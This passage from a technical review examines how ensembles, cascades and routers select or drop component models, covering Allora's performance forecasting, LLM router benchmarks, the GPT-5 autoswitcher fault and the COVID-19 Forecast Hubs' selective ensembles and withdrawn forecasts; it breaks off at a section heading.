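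The selector was not very accurate, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Pfitzner and colleagues calculated that a perfect selector would have reduced the typical error to 1.08°C, while a hypothetical system with the real selector and perfect biased models would have reduced it to 0.89°C. They concluded that improving the biased models offers the larger gain. The comparison seems unfair, because the hypothetical system makes no error whenever a biased model is active, which no real weather model could achieve.

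Another limit on the system's loss rises each time the selector switches on the wrong group of models. Unlike the ln N guarantee, it accounts for mistakenly leaving a useful model off, but nobody can calculate it until the outcomes are known.

In this system, checking the selector's decisions afterwards takes almost no extra work. The selector uses the spread of the ensemble's forecasts as an input, so sleeping models still produce forecasts, and the system has the biased ones even on days when it ignores them.

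### Forecasting each model's performance in Allora

Allora is a network that combines forecasts from independent participants, who use their own models and often private data. The network's simple method weights each model by its recent results. In *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting in Decentralized Learning Networks* (2025), Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues argue that such weights react too slowly when conditions change. They added separate models that forecast how well each component model will do in the next round.

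These performance forecasters are decision trees, trained by default on the previous 1,000 rounds. Their inputs include each model's latest forecast, its past losses and recent market prices. Pfeffer and colleagues tried three versions, each predicting a different quantity:

- Loss is the size of the model's error, on a logarithmic scale.
- Regret is the network's loss minus the model's loss, so a positive number means that the model did better than the network.
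- Standardised regret is the model's regret minus the average regret of all the models in that round, divided by their standard deviation.

(Loss here means the logarithm of the squared error, which is different from the log loss that Freund and colleagues use.)

The system then converts each prediction x into a weight:

weight = 3 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 0.75)))

Here x is the predicted regret divided by the spread across models. For standardised regret, the system subtracts 1 from the prediction first. A model with x = 2 gets a weight of 2.93, and a model with x = −1 gets 0.016, about half a per cent of that. This practically switches off the second model for that round, though it still submits a forecast.

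Pfeffer and colleagues first tested this on simulated prices. Of ten component models, one was accurate when prices drifted down, one when they drifted up and one when they had no drift. The other seven were controls that mostly guessed at random. In one run of 100 rounds, weighting the models by predicted standardised regret gave an average loss of 0.57, compared with 1.09 for the simple historical weighting, which repeatedly lagged when a drift began. The test was close to an ideal case for performance forecasting, because the researchers built in the pattern that the forecasters had to find.

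Over 100 repeats with each of nine sets of inputs, predicting standardised regret always worked best, followed by predicting regret and then predicting loss. Loss forecasters trained separately for each component model often failed to beat the simple historical weighting.

The reason is probably how the system turns predicted losses into weights. Each weight depends on whether the model is expected to beat the network, but the network's loss for the coming round isn't available yet, so the system uses the loss from the previous round. Suppose two models should have x values of 0.5 and 2.5, which give weights of 0.96 and 2.98. If the network did unusually badly in the previous round, both x values might be too high by 2. The weights would then be 2.98 and 3.00, and the system would treat the two models as almost equally good. Standardised regret avoids this because any shift shared by all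 the models cancels out.

The second test used real forecasts of the price of the cryptocurrency ether at five-minute intervals. Six models had submitted them to Allora's test network in June 2025. The table gives the median loss (lower is better) for the best version of each forecaster.

| Quantity predicted | Trained on 1,000 rounds | Trained on 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.797 | 1.791 |
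| Regret | 1.779 | worse than with 1,000 |
| Standardised regret | 1.782 | 1.773 |

With 1,000 training rounds, the loss forecasters again failed to beat the simple weighting consistently. With 3,000 or more, those trained separately for each model did beat it, so their failure was partly due to a lack of data. Regret forecasters got worse with more training, possibly because changes in the network's own performance had made the older figures out of date.

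The differences are small. The best loss forecaster and the best standardised-regret forecaster differ by 0.018, or about 2% to 4% in squared error, depending on the base of the logarithm. Each test covered only 500 rounds, less than two days of prices, and Pfeffer and colleagues used those same rounds to pick the best settings. They repeated each test 100 times, but on real data the repetitions only measure how much the results depend on randomness in tuning, not whether the ranking would hold in another week or for another kind of forecast.

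On the real data, the forecasters were better at predicting when a model would do badly than when it would do well. Pfeffer and colleagues suspect that the best results in a round are partly luck. If so, such a selector is more useful for rejecting models than for finding the next round's best model, and most of its errors will be rejecting models that would have been lucky.

All seven authors work at the Allora Foundation, and the paper appeared in Allora's own journal, so they have an interest in the method's success. They do report the unfavourable results for loss, the quantity the network was originally designed to predict, and have published the code for the standard forecaster. An independent test on other forecasting tasks would be more convincing.

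The experiments also leave out the network's stronger form of deactivation. Allora typically limits the number of models that count in a round to 32, and performance forecasters only rate models in that active set. *Merit-Based Sortition in Decentralized Systems* (Kruijssen, Valieva and colleagues, 2024) explains that better past performance raises a model's chance of selection, but inactive models always keep some chance of getting in. The test on real data had only six models, so none had to be left out, and the results don't show how often the network excludes a model that would have helped.

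## Cascades and routers that choose which model answers

In Allora, every active component model submits a forecast, and the network then weights the forecasts. When answers are expensive, a system can save money by running only one or two of its models on each case. A cascade tries the models in a fixed order, usually starting with the cheapest, and stops at the first one that seems confident enough. A router picks a model before any has answered.

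### How a cascade works

Streeter (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models*, showed how to build a cascade from existing models. The method pairs each model p with a second function, q̂, that predicts how accurate p will be on a given case x. With a threshold t, the rule is:

output = p(x) if q̂(x) ≥ t, otherwise "don't know"

A component model abstains by outputting "don't know", and the case then passes to the next model. The last model has no threshold, so the cascade answers every case.

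Streeter tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image classifiers. The second function, fitted to 25,000 images, estimated accuracy from three features of the model's output, including the gap between its two highest scores. A simple cut-off on the gap worked almost as well. One model, Inception-v3, classified 77% of all images correctly, but its accuracy was above 95% on the 44% of images it was most confident about.

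To choose the models and their order, Streeter's algorithm takes a set of labelled images and repeats three steps until none remain:

1. For each model, find the lowest threshold at which the images it answers meet an accuracy requirement.
2. Choose the model that answers the most images per unit of computing cost.
3. Set aside the images that this model answers.

The accuracy requirement is relative. For example, each model might have to get at least 99% as many images right as a reference model gets on the same images. A fixed requirement, such as 80% accuracy, could become impossible to meet, because every model may get the last few images wrong.

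Streeter proved that, under certain assumptions about the computation required, the resulting cascade needs at most four times as much computation as the most efficient cascade possible. Guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. In the experiments, a cascade of small models called MobileNets needed half as much computation as the largest MobileNet and was slightly more accurate.

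These image models are long out of date, but one of the MobileNet cascades shows a problem that also affects newer systems:

| Stage | Multiplications per image (millions) | Share of images answered | Accuracy on those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 40% | 88% |
| 2 | 77 | 16% | 73% |
| 3 | 162 | 18% | 62% |
| 4 | 150 | 7% | 45% |
| 5 | 569 | 19% | 45% |

This cascade uses about 314 million multiplications for an average image, compared with 569 million for the fifth model alone. The fifth model is the strongest and gets 70.6% of all ImageNet images right, but it gets only 45% of the images that the other four passed on to it right. The first model is the weakest, yet it gets 88% of the images it keeps right because those are the easy ones.

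### Why a stronger model can look worse

Suppose a small model answers 60% of cases and gets 96% of them right, while a large model answers the other 40% and gets 80% of those right. The system's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 89.6%. A rule that removes the model with the lowest observed accuracy would remove the large one.

The table uses invented figures to show what might happen if both models answered all of 1,000 cases. The system's records would not contain the large model's 588 right answers on the easier cases, and the system would not have used the small model's 220 right answers on the harder ones.

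| | 600 easier cases | 400 harder cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 576 right | 220 right | 79.6% |
| Large model | 588 right | 320 right | 90.8% |
| The cascade | 576 right | 320 right | 89.6% |

In this example the large model is better on both groups, and removing it would cut the system's accuracy by ten points. But the observed scores of 96% and 80% don't prove that it is the stronger model either, because they are consistent with an overall accuracy of 57.6% to 97.6% for the small model and 32% to 92% for the large one.

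A fair comparison scores both models on the same cases. To decide whether to keep the large model, the designer needs to know how many of the 400 harder cases the small model would get right. In a cascade, the small model has already answered these cases, so the system only has to record its answers. If fewer than 320 of those answers are right, removing the large model would lower accuracy.

Checking whether the small model loses accuracy on the 600 cases it keeps requires a shadow run of the large model on some of them. The sample should be random, as it should be when researchers force a system to attempt cases it would normally skip. A sample of only the cases where the small model was barely confident enough to keep them would again be harder than average.

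Streeter's accuracy requirement compares models fairly because it scores each one against the reference on the same images. Kolter and Maloof's algorithm, which deletes models for their past mistakes, also compares models fairly because all of them predict every case.

### Choosing before any model has answered

A router normally runs only one model per question, but it has to choose that model based on the question alone. It also leaves less evidence than a language-model team that removes agents during a discussion, because the models it doesn't choose never answer.

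Some vision systems use a similar controller to decide which of several models to activate for an image. *BICEC* (Burton-Barr et al.) describes a small classifier with a separate branch for each vision model, trained to recognise when that model is relevant. Designers can add the classifier to an existing system without retraining the system. Its 2024 predecessor, SICEC, also tried to send simpler images to models that need less computation.

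Burton-Barr et al. report significant savings in time and energy. However, the models in these systems can have different jobs. If a vision controller wrongly leaves off the only model that does a particular job, that part of the output is missing, whereas the user still gets an answer when a router picks a poor language model.

### The fault in GPT-5's switcher

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with an automatic router. VentureBeat reported that the router assigned each prompt to one of four versions (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and had been out of service for "a chunk of the day", and that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets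 bumpy* (2025) quoted it.

Information Age reported that some users noticed mathematics and spelling errors like those earlier models had made. It isn't clear how many of these errors came from the fault, since a language model can make them even when the router is working. Users were also angry about losing the previous model, GPT-4o. Quartz reported complaints and a petition, and OpenAI restored the model within a day.

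Altman promised to adjust the "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often, to show more clearly which model was answering, and to make the thinking mode easier to switch on by hand. The Decoder (2025) later reported that users could select GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro directly. This let users override the router when they suspected it had chosen the wrong model.

In his statement, Altman did not explain what broke, exactly how long the fault lasted, how many prompts it affected, which versions answered them or how OpenAI had changed the decision boundary. Without those details, outsiders can't separate the router's errors from the models' errors. OpenAI could estimate the damage by rerunning a random sample of that day's prompts on the versions that a working router would have chosen.

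### Routers compared with the best single model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods on a common set of questions. One test used 20 small language models and 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies:

| How the system chooses a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.79% |
| The weakest router, RouterDC | 61.33% |
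| The best single model for every question | 68.01% |
| The best router, Avengers | 71.94% |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 73.10% |
| A perfect choice for each question | 91.64% |

The best router scores 3.9 points higher than the best single model, about a sixth of the gain a perfect router would achieve. Its score is close to that of choosing one model per dataset, so it has probably learned which models suit mathematics or programming but little about individual questions.

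Li and colleagues found that routers often miss the few models that have the right answer. The choice of model mattered most on 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly. Avengers, one of the routers, got only 24.6% of these questions right, though picking a model at random would have got at most 15%.

In a second test with 13 larger models, the best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model. A router could also match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several other routers never matched it. The commercial router OpenRouter did 24.7% worse than GPT-5, although it chose from a different pool of models.

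More elaborate routing methods don't seem to help much. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*, and the top five differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the best just looks up similar training questions and picks the model that did well on them. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. Raising the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, along with other improvements to training, gained only 1.24 points on average.

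Some of the measured gap between a router and a perfect choice of model is due to luck. According to *The Capability Frontier* (2026), picking the best model for each question after seeing the results counts lucky answers as skill. If 20 models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but no router could predict which.

Lu and colleagues checked for this kind of luck by sampling ten answers from each model and counting the model as right only if most of them were. On their own benchmark, the score for perfect routing fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. The check can't detect lucky guesses that a model repeats every time, but it suggests most of the gap is real. Lu and colleagues think routers may need part of a model's answer before choosing, which would make them more like cascades.

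### A random choice that is hard to beat

Commercial routers did worse in a newer test. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) ran six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions for *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They compared each with a baseline that picks at random between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that matches the router's total cost. For example, if the two models cost $2 and $20 per thousand questions and a router costs $11, the baseline sends half the questions to each model.

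None of the routers beat the baseline. Their accuracy was 1.0 to 10.5 points lower, and only the smallest difference was within the margin of error. The result also held when the baseline could use only the models available to the router. Wang and colleagues work at a company, Fastino Labs, and built their own router, but it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below the baseline, so they were not presenting it as the better option.

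The commercial routers took little account of difficulty, and Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers encourages this. In their model, a question has difficulty d, and the two language models have abilities θ₁ and θ₂. The expected gain from using the stronger model is:

gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the expensive model has an ability of 2 and the cheap model an ability of 0. On a question of difficulty 1, the expensive model has a 73% chance of being right and the cheap one 27%, a gain of 46 percentage points. At difficulty 5, the chances are 4.7% and 0.7%, a gain of only 4 points. A router that maximises right answers per dollar will therefore leave the hardest questions with the cheap model. In the actual data, sending the second-hardest fifth of questions to the expensive model gave 6.3 points more accuracy than sending it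 the hardest fifth.

Wang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the scoring. Sending very hard questions to the cheap model is reasonable if all right answers are equally valuable and cost is the main concern. But a person with a very hard question then gets the model less likely to answer it correctly, and the average accuracy doesn't show this. The policy also complicates the selection effect, because the cheap model may receive both the easiest and the hardest questions.

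### When a router settles on one model

A router can also stop using most of its models without anyone choosing to remove them. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied routers on RouterBench, an older benchmark with 11 models. As the budget per question rose, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A perfect router, choosing the cheapest model among those tied for the best answer, would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20% of the questions.

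To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into its average over all questions and the part that varied from question to question. When a cheap and an expensive model were equally good, three types of router preferred the expensive one between 79% and 98% of the time. This preference came from the expensive model's higher average score. It was at least as strong when the routers used only the averages, and it fell to between 46% and 49%, about chance, when they used only the question-specific part.

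In an even more extreme case, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave GPT-5-mini each question and a short description of the strengths of 15 models, and asked it to pick the best model for that question. GPT-5-mini chose the same model, the best single one, every time. The system was therefore exactly as accurate as that model alone, but had the added cost of running the router.

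A router can also learn to always choose a weak model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers on questions for which the smallest of four models was the right choice 79.3% of the time. The standard routers learned to choose that model for every question. These routers did the same when Garg and Sagtani shuffled the training labels, which suggests that they had learned only which label was most common.

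Leaving a model unused has much the same effect as deactivating it, and the system's records can't show whether that model has become the better choice. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists outdated routers as a separate failure, which occurs when the models in the pool change after the router is trained. Regular shadow runs on a small random sample of questions would help detect both problems.

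### When every model is wrong

Even a perfect router can't give a right answer if none of its models has one. Let β be the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Chen points out that any router, cascade or vote that outputs one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. The most it can gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. (A system that can abstain may still have a higher selective accuracy, since it can skip the questions that all its models get wrong.)

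Removing a component model lowers this ceiling by the share of questions that only that model answered correctly. A model with poor average accuracy can therefore be worth keeping if the selector can pick it for those questions.

Researchers often measure how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated, but this doesn't determine β. Chen proves this for three or more models, and a small example shows why. Suppose that models A, B and C answer four questions:

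| | Wrong models in the first set | Wrong models in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| Question 2 | A | A and C |
| Question 3 | B | B and C |
| Question 4 | C | none |

In both sets, each model gets two questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But a perfect router could get only 75% right on the first set, compared with 100% on the second.

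Measuring β requires grading every model's answers to the same questions and counting the questions that all of them get wrong. The result is very sensitive to grading mistakes. In June 2026, Chen reported that all 67 models in one test had failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a β of 5.2%. After an audit, *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win* (Chen, 2026) attributed all 17 to evaluation errors. Sixteen came from faulty grading, such as reference answers that no response could match, and one from an answer that had been cut short.

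The corrected count is zero out of 330, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 1%. The best single model scored 98.8% on these problems, so even a perfect choice of model would have added only 1.2 points.

Garg and Sagtani found similar problems with much smaller models. For 17.0% of 51,689 questions, an AI judge marked none of their four models' answers as fully correct. But on the MMLU exam questions, a length limit had cut off 65% of the answers. The judge marked the largest model right on 58.3% of those questions, while a comparison with the answer key gave 82.1%. On medical exam questions, the judge marked the large models too generously, so judging errors can also hide cases where all the models fail.

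With the grading corrected, Chen concludes that the main difficulty is knowing which model to trust. Agreement among models is not always a good guide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions in a legal test, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

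## COVID-19 forecast ensembles that dropped models and withdrew forecasts

Unlike a router, the US and European COVID-19 Forecast Hubs kept and published every model's forecasts, including those a more selective ensemble would have ignored. Researchers could therefore test whether leaving those forecasts out would have helped.

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the US project, which a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Any team that used the required format could submit weekly forecasts of reported infections ("cases"), hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 the Hub had collected forecasts from 110 models. In a typical week, about 30 models forecast cases and 37 forecast deaths. Participation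 was voluntary, so teams joined late, skipped weeks and dropped out.

The European Hub, funded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, worked in much the same way. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) covers its first year, March 2021 to March 2022, when 48 models contributed forecasts for 32 countries.

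Each week, both Hubs combined the submissions into a single forecast. For each target, such as deaths in Ohio two weeks ahead, a team submitted a set of quantiles. A 0.9 quantile of 130, for example, means the team sees a 90% chance of 130 deaths or fewer. At first, the Hubs took the mean of the teams' figures at each quantile. The US Hub switched to the median in July 2020, and the European Hub did so a year later. If three models put the 0.9 quantile at 130, 150 and 900, the mean is 393 and the median is 150.

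Extreme forecasts like the third one did occur. In February 2021, Ohio's data briefly contained a large spike of deaths from earlier dates, and some models produced wildly high forecasts from it. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) found that mean ensembles were usually about as good as median ensembles, but occasionally failed badly because of such forecasts.

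In Europe, the combined forecast scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% of those for deaths. But it weighted every model equally, including some with poor records, so an obvious way to improve it was to keep only the best models.

### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

Both Hubs used the weighted interval score, for which lower is better. It depends on how far each quantile is from the number eventually reported:

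score = (1/K) × Σₖ 2 × (1[y ≤ qₖ] − τₖ) × (qₖ − y)

Here y is the reported number, K is the number of quantiles, and qₖ is the forecast for the quantile at level τₖ. The term 1[y ≤ qₖ] is 1 if the reported number is at or below that forecast and 0 otherwise. If a forecast has only a median, the score is the size of the error.

Suppose that two teams both expect about 100 cases, but one is more certain than the other:

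| | 0.1 quantile | Median | 0.9 quantile | Score if there are 110 cases | Score if there are 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 80 | 100 | 130 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Wide forecast | 50 | 100 | 160 | 10.7 | 24.0 |

With 150 cases, the narrow forecast's three quantiles contribute 14, 50 and 36, which average 33.3. Its 0.9 quantile is only 20 cases too low, but the score penalises each case above that quantile nine times as heavily as each case below it. The score therefore rewards a narrow range that contains the actual count but heavily penalises one that misses it.

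Scores also grow with the size of the epidemic, because a 10% error is 10 cases in a week with 100 cases and 10,000 in a week with 100,000. Researchers therefore usually divide a model's score by that of a simple baseline, which forecasts that the latest weekly number will repeat and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes. A relative score below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

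Interval coverage is a separate measure, the share of reported numbers that fall inside the forecast interval. A 95% interval runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile, and it should contain the reported number 95% of the time. If it contains far fewer, the forecasts are overconfident. (This has nothing to do with coverage in the sense of the share of targets that a system attempts.)

### The ten best models in the United States

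Ray and colleagues compared the median of all models with ensembles that favoured models with good past results. They tried many versions between July 2020 and April 2021, and the ensembles that favoured past performers did better for both cases and deaths. On 3 May 2021 they stopped changing their methods and began a second test on new forecasts, which ran until March 2022. Testing on new forecasts guards against choosing a method that happens to suit old data.

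Their main selective method had three steps each week:

1. Rank the models by their relative scores over the previous 12 weeks and keep the best ten.
2. Give each of these a weight proportional to e^(−θr), where r is the model's relative score.
3. Take the weighted median of their forecasts at each quantile.

The parameter θ controls how strongly the system favours the best models. At θ = 0, all ten models have equal weight. At θ = 5, a model with a relative score of 0.6 has about 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 1.0. The system reset θ each week to the value that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks.

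In the second test, selection improved the forecasts of deaths but made the forecasts of cases worse. The selective ensemble for deaths beat the median of all models in nearly every week, and in November 2021 the US Hub adopted it as its official method for forecasting deaths. For cases, the selective ensemble's average score was about 2,387 weekly cases per state higher, and therefore worse, than that of the median of all models. A version using a weighted mean scored about 2,005 higher than the same median.

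Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistently the best models performed. A few models, including UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths well throughout, and the system could identify them. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by a few weeks, so a rise in cases gives advance warning. Cases have no such clear early signal, and the models that had recently forecast them best were often just continuing the latest trend.

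The case forecasts from summer 2021 show how this went wrong. A model called LNQ-ens1 had been the best for months, and the selective ensemble did well while it included that model. In June, the LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting forecasts, and much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to forecast rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score, so the ensemble gave it more weight. But the model kept forecasting growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, one of the few models to forecast the rise of the Omicron wave.

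The system gave these models more influence just before they failed. A fixed list of trusted models would not have solved this, because each model helped at the start of a wave and did harm near the peak. Ray and colleagues used the eventual results to calculate the best weights for each week, and found that they were only weakly related to the best weights for the next week.

Limiting the weight of any one model helped, which makes sense because a model with more than half the weight practically determines the weighted median. In a later analysis of the same forecasts, the best limits for cases were around 20% to 30%, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. The Hub used a limit of 30% from January 2022. Since Ray and colleagues chose that limit after seeing the results, the improvement would probably be smaller on new data.

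They also considered removing forecasts that looked extreme, but saw that this could easily remove the only correct one. At the start of each new wave, at most two models correctly forecast the growth in cases, and their forecasts looked much like others that predicted explosive growth that never came. Taking the median has a milder version of the same problem, because two correct models out of 30 can hardly move it.

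### Recent performers against all models in Europe

When Ray and colleagues tried the same selective methods on the European Hub's forecasts, the plain median did better than those methods for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries. The system chose its ten best models for the whole continent, so in many countries only a few of the ten had submitted forecasts.

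Sherratt and colleagues kept all the models and gave more weight to those with better past scores. The table shows the resulting scores relative to the baseline.

| Weeks ahead | Cases, weighted median | Cases, plain median | Deaths, weighted median | Deaths, plain median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

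Weighting the models never improved the median ensemble. It did improve the mean ensemble, cutting its relative score for deaths one week ahead from 1.81 to 0.65, presumably by reducing the influence of models that made extreme forecasts. The unweighted median scored 0.61 and did not require the models' past results.

Neither test is ideal for judging selection, because the first often left too few models in a country and the second didn't remove any. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by choosing models separately for each country. They used forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 weekly dates from March 2021 to March 2022. On each date, they ranked the models by their scores over the previous four weeks and combined the best 3, 5, 8 or 10, using both medians and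 means, with either equal weights or weights based on recent scores. They compared each result with the unweighted median of all models.

Averaged over the five countries, the ensembles of selected models mostly scored close to the full ensemble. Each selection method did better in some countries and worse in others. For deaths, selection worsened scores more often than it improved them, and the largest losses were also for deaths. The clearest improvement was for cases in Poland with a weighted median, but Becker and colleagues found nothing distinctive about the models chosen there, so the improvement may be due to chance. Results in countries with fewer models were somewhat less favourable to selection.

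Becker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Germany and Poland by Bracher and colleagues (2021), which rated models over three weeks and found no systematic benefit from weighting them by past results.

The European results for deaths seem to conflict with the American ones, and one likely reason is that the American rankings were based on far more scores. Becker and colleagues used forecasts one and two weeks ahead in a single country, so four weeks gave them about seven scores per model. In the United States, 12 weeks of forecasts for 50 states gave roughly 2,000, although many were closely related. The number of scores can't be the whole explanation, because the American rankings for cases had just as many and were still a poor guide to which models to use. Selecting models seems to work only when there are enough scores to identify the best ones and those models stay good.

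### Why a fourth model helps more than a tenth

Becker and colleagues also tested the effect of size by building every possible ensemble of each size from the models that had submitted forecasts for at least half of the year. With ten models, for instance, there are 210 possible ensembles of four. Larger ensembles generally did better. The biggest improvement usually came between two and four models, after which the gains became small or stopped. Nearly all ensembles with at least four models beat the baseline.

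A simple formula gives the same pattern. Suppose that n models are equally good, that their errors average zero with a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.5, two models reduce the variance to 75% of a single model's, four reduce it to 62.5%, and ten reduce it to 55%. Even an unlimited number could only reduce it to 50%, because the models share the rest of their errors. (The formula applies to means, but Becker and colleagues got very similar results with means and medians.)

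By the same formula, cutting ten models to three raises the ensemble's error variance from 55% to about 67% of a single model's. To make up for this, the chosen three would each need an error variance about 18% smaller than the average model's in the coming weeks, not just in the weeks used to rank them. When models are similar in quality, a good recent record is partly luck, so the chosen models' advantage tends to shrink after selection.

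Some small ensembles beat the full one, but Becker and colleagues only knew which ones after seeing the results. Larger ensembles also varied less in quality, which made the choice of members less important. Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the plain median.

Mixing types of model, such as statistical models and models that simulate how the disease spreads, showed no clear benefit, but the comparison is weak because few ensembles contained only one type. The result is still surprising, because the formula suggests that combining models whose errors differ should help. One possible reason is that two models of different types can still make the same mistake when a new variant arrives.

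This advice might not suit an ensemble with much worse models. The European data contained no models that were clearly poor throughout, and Becker and colleagues accept that removing such models might help. Some bad forecasters may also have stopped submitting forecasts, since models with poor recent forecasts of deaths were slightly more likely to be missing the following week.

### The forecasts the Hub and the CDC withdrew

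The US Hub's organisers also stopped issuing some forecasts. At first, the Hub's official ensemble predicted cases up to four weeks ahead and hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. In September 2021 the organisers judged the longer forecasts too unreliable and cut the limits to one week for cases and 14 days for admissions. They continued to forecast deaths up to four weeks ahead.

Here the whole system abstained. The official ensemble's coverage fell from 100% to 25% of targets for cases and to 50% for daily hospital admissions, where each target is one combination of place, date and number of weeks ahead.

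A system's average score can improve when it drops its hardest targets. In the European Hub, the plain median's relative scores for forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead were 0.64, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.78, an average of 0.71. If the hub had issued only the one-week forecasts, the average would have improved to 0.64.

The US Hub kept the withdrawn forecasts on record through a second ensemble, the COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble, which continued to forecast cases up to four weeks ahead and hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. It worked as a public shadow run for the official ensemble. Cramer and colleagues also describe a joint ensemble of the Hub and the CDC, whose limits on how far ahead it forecast changed regularly under rules based on recent performance. A rule like this can restore the longer forecasts when they improve, but only if someone keeps producing and scoring them in the meantime.

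On 22 December 2021 the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts because they were unreliable. The Hub kept collecting them, so Ray and colleagues could include the Omicron wave of January 2022 in their test. They found that JHUAPL-Bucky predicted the wave's rise and then overshot its peak.

### Intervals that failed when cases were rising

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) analysed 9.7 million forecasts covering the whole period in which the CDC published case forecasts. About 97% of them were for individual counties.

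The forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing quickly. The 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported numbers during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when people planning for a surge most needed forecasts. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the numbers reported across the states and territories.

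Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. The baseline always predicts no change, which is a poor forecast at the start of a wave. It still beat most models in periods of rapid growth or decline because their prediction intervals were narrower than the baseline's and understated the uncertainty.

The last ensemble forecasts the CDC published, in December 2021, had the highest (worst) weighted interval scores of the whole period for the country, the states and the large counties. This is partly because the score grows with the number of cases, and Omicron caused an enormous number. But in most places, the reported number also fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

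The CDC withdrew the forecasts after they failed, although it had seen similar failures in earlier waves. Relying on recent results has the same weakness here as in the selective ensemble. The forecasts did best in the quiet periods between waves, so an organiser who waits for bad results will tend to withdraw them during a surge, and one who waits for good results will tend to restore them just before the next surge. Lopez and colleagues suggest accounting for the phase of the epidemic when making forecasts. An organiser could do the same when deciding which forecasts to publish, though turning points are hard to recognise as they happen.

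Withdrawing forecasts also deprived users of the better ones. The ensemble still beat the baseline overall, and Lopez and colleagues think case forecasts may be useful alongside other evidence, such as hospital data. Publishing wider intervals instead would have covered more of the reported numbers, but intervals wide enough for the start of the Omicron wave might have been too vague to plan with.

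The study itself left out many forecasts. Altogether, 67 teams had submitted almost 15 million, and Lopez and colleagues included 64.8% of them, from 24 teams. To qualify, a team had to meet these conditions:

- It submitted every required quantile for one, two, three and four weeks ahead.
- It covered at least 50 states and territories (counting Washington, DC), or at least 75% of counties for the county analysis.
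- It submitted forecasts for at least half of the weeks.

The rule is reasonable because teams that forecast different places and times are hard to compare. But it removes teams for reasons that may be related to their accuracy. It would exclude a team that gave up after a few bad months, as well as one that forecast a single state unusually well. The results describe the teams that took part widely and regularly, and the average quality of all 15 million forecasts could be better or worse. The Hub's public archive contains the other 5.3 million forecasts, so researchers can still score them.

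### Scoring teams that skip weeks

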